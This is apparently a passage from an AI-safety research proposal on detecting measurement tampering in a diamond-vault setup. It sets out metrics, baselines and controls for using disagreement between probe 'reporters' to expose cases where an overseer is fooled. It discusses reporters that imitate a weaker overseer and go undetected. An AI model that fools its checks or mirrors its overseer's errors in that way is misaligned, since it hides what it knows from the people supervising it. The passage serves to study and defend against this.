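Precision is the share of disputes in which the stand-in is wrong, and recall is the share of the stand-in's errors that the reporters dispute. Suppose the reporters dispute 6,000 of the 20,000 untrusted programs, including 1,800 of the 2,000 fake positives. Recall is then 90%, but precision is only 30%, compared with 10% for choosing programs at random. Both figures depend on the number of reporters and the tolerance, so the experimenter should report them for several values of each. The experimenter should also vary the share of fake positives from 10% down to zero, to see how many disputes remain when there are none.

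The next measure is how many reliable answers it takes to choose a good reporter, and how accurate that reporter is. The obvious baseline is a new probe trained on the same answers. In Jayabahu's game, adding a few hundred labelled rival trials was enough for perfect scores, so the disagreement method would have to show an advantage with far fewer labels, perhaps 16. Another baseline is probing for evidence of tampering, which needs no reliable answers.

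#### Controls

Some controls test whether the experiment could have succeeded. The experimenter should take a separate batch of new programs and train one reporter on the truth labels and another on the stand-in's verdicts. If the reporter trained on the truth labels is inaccurate, either the predictor lacks the information or the class contains no translator. If that reporter is accurate on new programs but falls outside the tolerance on the training distribution, the tolerance is too tight. Adding both reporters to a sample of known simulators would then show how much a single translator changes the disputes.

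Other controls look for easier explanations of a good result:

- Random probes show how much accuracy comes from choosing among many directions. Mallen and colleagues used this control.
- Reporters that read a different model show whether the predictor's own knowledge matters. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on the cases, about 20% of its data, where the two models' predictions about correctness differ.
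- Changes to the layout of a program that leave the diamond alone show whether reporters respond to format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but differences in format explained the whole result.
- Questions without a correct answer show how many disputes come from ambiguity.
- Programs in which the diamond is safe but looks stolen remove the advantage of knowing which way tampering errs.

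A first run could use the rule that all measurements must be positive to stand in for the human. Later runs should use a weaker language model instead, as Finke and colleagues did, because a fixed rule is much easier to imitate than a model that reasons and makes mistakes. Using two weaker models of different ability would make the test harder, because a reporter that imitates the better one could go undetected, like the inspector simulator in the vault. The new programs should therefore include some that both models misjudge, with truth labels that neither model supplied.
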